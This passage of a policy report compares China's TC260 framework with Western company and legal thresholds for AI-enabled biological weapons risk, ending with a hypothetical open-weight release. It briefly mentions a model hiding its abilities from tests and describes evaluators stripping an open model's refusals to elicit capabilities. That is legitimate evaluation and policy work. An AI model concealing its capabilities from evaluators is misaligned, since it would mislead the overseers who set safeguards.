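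Emergency planning is another shared idea. In September 2025, TC260 released guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, though their reporting channels could eventually be used for catastrophic ones. A provider whose chatbot had helped someone with a pathogen could use those channels, but would probably have to judge the incident's severity itself.

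### What the Framework lacks

A laboratory manager can check an official list to see whether controls apply to an organism, but an AI developer has no similar way to check whether a scientific paper is "sensitive data". TC260 could partly solve this by referring developers to the lists that the state already keeps for exports and laboratories. Developers could start a keyword filter from the names on those lists, and inspectors could check whether they had used them. The filter would be crude, because it would also catch vaccine research on the same organisms, and it would miss new agents not on the lists.

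The Framework also has no licensing requirement. The closest equivalent is the 2024 proposal to register AI systems above an unstated threshold, which would not necessarily let officials refuse a registration. TC260 did not name an authority for biological misuse, and advised service providers to report safety incidents to "competent authorities", which could mean the CAC, the police or a health department. Biosecurity law is much clearer about who must report and who must respond when a pathogen goes missing from a laboratory.

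TC260 could not have added licences or fines to the Framework, because a technical document cannot create them. But the Framework's low rank doesn't explain its missing definitions. TC260-003 had the same rank, and it specified 31 risks, minimum numbers of test questions and a pass mark. TC260 can evidently write precise guidance on subjects its members know well.

Export control is the part of the law most likely to fill some of these gaps. China had introduced new export controls on AI by the end of October 2026, but Concordia AI judged them "not the end of open weight" models. If so, most Chinese developers can still publish their models' weights, and the controls would help with biological risk only if they covered models with unusual biological ability.

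### Whether biosecurity bodies helped to draft it

Sheehan and Singer, Lin, and Xinhua name no biosecurity body among the drafters of versions 2.0 and 3.0. But all three accounts list some participants only by type, such as research institutes, so a university biosecurity centre could have taken part without being named.

The text gives some reason to doubt that biosecurity specialists had much influence on it. They would probably have asked TC260 to define sensitive data and to treat pathogens separately from nuclear material, which is far easier to count and guard.

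The biological language doesn't seem to have come from China's arms control officials either. China published a white paper on arms control in November 2025, two months after Framework 2.0. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the white paper raises the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but no other use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If those officials had written TC260's passage, they would probably have repeated the biological concern in their own paper.

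The regulator has since shown more interest. On 10 September 2026, four days before TC260 released Framework 3.0, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI with biology. This makes the CAC more likely to ask biologists for help with later standards, though it doesn't show that the CAC had done so by then.

### The thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

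By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published policies that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, while Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not.

Many of the policies follow from commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more signed later. Three of the 20 signatories are Chinese (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI), but none is among METR's twelve companies.

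Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by METR, has two thresholds for CBRN weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. It reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme that already has experts. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached either level, partly from trials that measure how much novices benefit from access to the model.

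OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) covers biological and chemical threats together. A model is "High" if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. A model is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

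Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) has one CBRN level. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The definition depends more on the size of the harm than on the user's education, so a model that helped many people cause small incidents might not reach the level.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also specify a baseline to compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small increases could add up to a large danger without any single model appearing responsible. Suppose novices succeed at a task 5 percent of the time with the tools of 2021, 10 percent with last year's model, and 14 percent with a new one. The new model's uplift is 9 percentage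 points against OpenAI's baseline, but only 4 against last year's model. TC260 sets no baseline, so a Chinese developer could choose its own.

These thresholds have affected model releases. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August under its safeguards for High biological capability. Both companies took these steps as a precaution, without proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

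### The EU's Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's requirements, but not from these duties.

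The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to fulfil the duties. A company may sign it or show its compliance in another way. CBRN is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, from designing a weapon to using it, and significantly increasing the damage they could do. It therefore covers both the novice in TC260's 2024 passage and the trained terrorist in the 2025 passage.

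The Code has no biological threshold of its own. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires each signatory to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, but the signatory decides where each tier begins. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached, so the company has to plan for a model more dangerous than its current one.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the British think tank BISI, notes that the Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

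### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, among other ways.

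The law excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion works like a baseline for uplift. A developer can rely on it if a textbook contains the same answer, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The section METR quotes requires them to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state does not choose the threshold or the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

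New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's, and it now requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report to the state. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

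### Six questions

The company rows show the policies that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Text | What harm? | Who causes it? | What triggers action? | What test? | What safeguard follows? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0 | People learn to make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Extremists or terrorists | No specific trigger | None for biology | Exclude sensitive data from training | Voluntary guidance |
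| Biosecurity Law | Biological weapons, bioterrorism, accidents, epidemics | Anyone | A banned act, or work with listed or graded items | Risk assessment of research, not of AI models | Approval, secure laboratories, limits on buyers | Binding |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons | People with basic technical training; state programmes at the higher level | Model reaches CBRN-3 or CBRN-4 | Company's own, including trials with novices | Stronger limits on use and protection of the model's parameters | Voluntary policy |
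| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats | Novices; experts at the higher level | Model reaches High or Critical | Company's own | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Voluntary policy |
| Google DeepMind | Severe CBRN harm | People with low to medium resources | Model reaches CBRN uplift level 1 | Company's own, using reference scenarios | Measures against misuse and theft | Voluntary policy |
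| EU Act and Code | CBRN attacks or accidents | Mainly malicious actors | Over 10²⁵ operations or designation; then the provider's own tiers | Evaluation of CBRN risk, normally with outside evaluators | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level or do not release | Act binding; Code optional |
| California SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not limited to a group | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Whatever the developer's framework provides | Follow the published framework; report incidents | Binding |
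| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, much as in California | Not limited to a group | Much as in California | Whatever the developer's framework provides | Follow the published framework; report within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |

The company policies are only partly voluntary. Anthropic chose to write its policy, but California now requires large developers to follow the policies they publish, so breaking it could lead to a fine. The state leaves the content of these policies to the developers.

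Thresholds based on computing power can miss capable models. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. Yet V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, beat human experts on the Shanghai laboratory's test of hazardous biological knowledge. The Framework sets no minimum model size, so TC260's advice on training data applies to V3 as it does to larger models.

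Specialised biological tools are an even larger gap, since many are far smaller than a chatbot. According to BISI, 23 percent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open-source. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. The 2023 US executive order had a separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, but neither the EU nor California has one. Among the companies in METR's comparison, G42 of Abu Dhabi says it needs to develop measures for biological design tools and admits there is less research to build on.

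### One open-weight model under three sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese company trains a general model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and plans to publish its parameters in China and Europe. Suppose also that the model finds 50 percent of the mistakes in BioLP-Bench, a test of spotting the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The specialists in the Shanghai laboratory's comparison found 38.4 percent.

Framework 2.0 applies before the test, because it says the company should exclude sensitive weapons data from training. The score doesn't show that the company failed to do so, since a model can learn to correct ordinary laboratory procedures from ordinary biology. TC260 did not say whether such material is sensitive, so the company decides for itself.

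The score does not trigger any required action. TC260 did not require this test or say what a high score would mean. A regulator could raise the model's grade in response. Ability in biology is not one of the three grading factors, but "level of intelligence" might include it. The company could publish the model immediately without departing from any confirmed recommendation about biological testing.

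China's commerce ministry could still decide that the model needs an export licence, and the CAC could raise concerns if the company also offered the model as a public service. The company might also be cautious, for instance by releasing the model in stages, as Concordia AI says Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. But the company would be relying on its own judgement about when the next stage was safe.

In Europe, the company has crossed the AI Act's computing threshold, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also assess systemic risks, whether or not it signs the Code. No Chinese company was among the first signatories in August 2025, and a company that did not sign would have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

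If the company signs the Code, it must investigate CBRN risk further. The Code requires evaluators to try to draw out the abilities that a realistic attacker could obtain. For an open-weight model, evaluators should therefore remove its refusals and train it further on relevant biology. The company must then compare the results with its own tiers. The model has reached a tier set at "outperforms specialists at troubleshooting". If the tier is instead "enables a novice to complete the laboratory work", the score alone doesn't show whether the model has reached it, and the company would need a trial with people or some other evidence.

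The company decides first whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code doesn't specify what score is too high. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also send the Commission a report on the model explaining the decision. The Commission can disagree, evaluate the model and order its withdrawal. A withdrawal order can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, so for an open-weight model, the Commission's enforcement powers are most useful before publication, when it has had the least time to examine the model.

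If OpenAI had made the same model, its internal Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence and advise the company's leadership, which decides. The score would be a reason to investigate whether the model was High but would not settle it, because High means real help to novices compared with the tools of 2021. The 2026 trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory, shows that a test score can greatly overstate how much a model helps in practice.

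If the leadership decided that the model was High, OpenAI could not deploy it until safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Most of its usual safeguards don't work on a downloaded model, so OpenAI would probably have to keep the model on its own servers or train a new one without the dangerous material. It faced a milder version of this decision in August 2025, when it published its gpt-oss models. Before release, it trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and concluded that even the copy did not reach High.

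OpenAI's policy gives no score that counts as High and doesn't fix how much effort the testers must put into modifying an open model.

California's law would not apply to the model in this example, because its developer used less than a third of the computing power needed to trigger the law.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety, rather than a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For this model, the company could first give access to vetted laboratories, then offer a monitored public service, and publish the parameters only if tests on modified copies showed little danger. A Chinese developer could follow this plan under the Framework, and a European regulator would probably welcome it. But publishing the parameters cannot be reversed, so the plan works only if the company is prepared to withhold them.

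Delaying a model's release would also have limited benefit if competitors caught up. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release carried by AAP in November 2025, put open-weight models less than a year behind the industry leaders. If one company holds back its model, another may publish a similar one within months. The delay could still allow time to improve DNA screening or develop vaccines.

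### Criticisms of the company policies

The main objection to the Western approach is that companies set their own thresholds and can change them. In its earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company did this, the least careful one would set the level of safeguards for the others.

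Stelling and Murray's study quantifies this objection. The researchers, all at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

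The largest gap was in governance, where the combined best practice scored 75 percent and the median company scored 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits, and only Anthropic described a position similar to a chief risk officer. Banks ordinarily have both, so the newness of the technology seems a weak reason for AI companies to lack them.

Stelling and colleagues also found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" rather than conditions an outsider could measure. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including pauses. TC260's instruction to exclude "sensitive" data is similarly vague, so the Chinese and Western texts differ less than they first appear to.

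The scores need some caution. Siméon Campos helped write both the study and the 2025 paper that its benchmark comes from, so the benchmark is not independent of the people who did the scoring. The study measures whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so a company with careful practices but a short policy would score badly. The study acknowledges these limits and accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Aviation developed its present standards after decades of learning from accidents.

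The companies' best defence is that nobody yet knows the right number. In the passage METR quotes, Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as flexible while the understanding of frontier risks is "nascent and evolving". If a regulator fixed a pass mark on today's biology tests, it might find next year that every model exceeded it, harmless or not. All 18 models in the Shanghai laboratory's tests already beat the experts on WMDP.

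That is a good argument against fixed scores, but a weaker one for letting companies loosen their policies without explanation. When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, California now requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This lets the public see when a developer changes a threshold, although the state can't forbid the change.

AAP reports that the number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that it is still uncertain how well the frameworks work in practice.

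### Criticisms of the Chinese text

Critics of the Framework have a simpler complaint, that it has no biological threshold. Even a vague company policy requires someone to test the model and decide whether it has crossed a line. Under the Framework, a developer may never make that assessment, and outsiders can't accuse the developer of breaking a commitment because it hasn't made one.

Defenders of the Chinese approach can reply that the text is only the first stage. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would. A Chinese standard could also apply the same threshold to every developer, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the danger differently. According to The Standard, China relies on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed putting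 independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates.

China's speed in setting standards has not yet helped with biological weapons, because TC260 would first have to choose a test and a threshold, which the companies and the EU have not managed to do either. China could adopt an unsuitable threshold faster than anyone else, or it could wait for other countries to try several methods and then require the best one, which would be a sensible use of its system.

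Another defence is that China and the West may differ less about the danger than their documents suggest. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. This is plausible for the experts who write about biological misuse, but less reassuring about regulation, because how regulators rank risks determines which ones get a mandatory test, and Chinese regulators have so far given priority to content.

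The strongest argument for the Framework, which its defenders seldom make, is that TC260 advises developers to filter training data. Filtering does not depend on a test, so it still works if a model hides its abilities or the test is out of date. It also protects open-weight models better than refusals do. The EU's Code mentions filtering as one of several possible safeguards, while TC260 recommends it to every developer. If TC260 defined "sensitive data" and asked developers to publish what they had removed, China would have a more specific rule on filtering than the EU or California.
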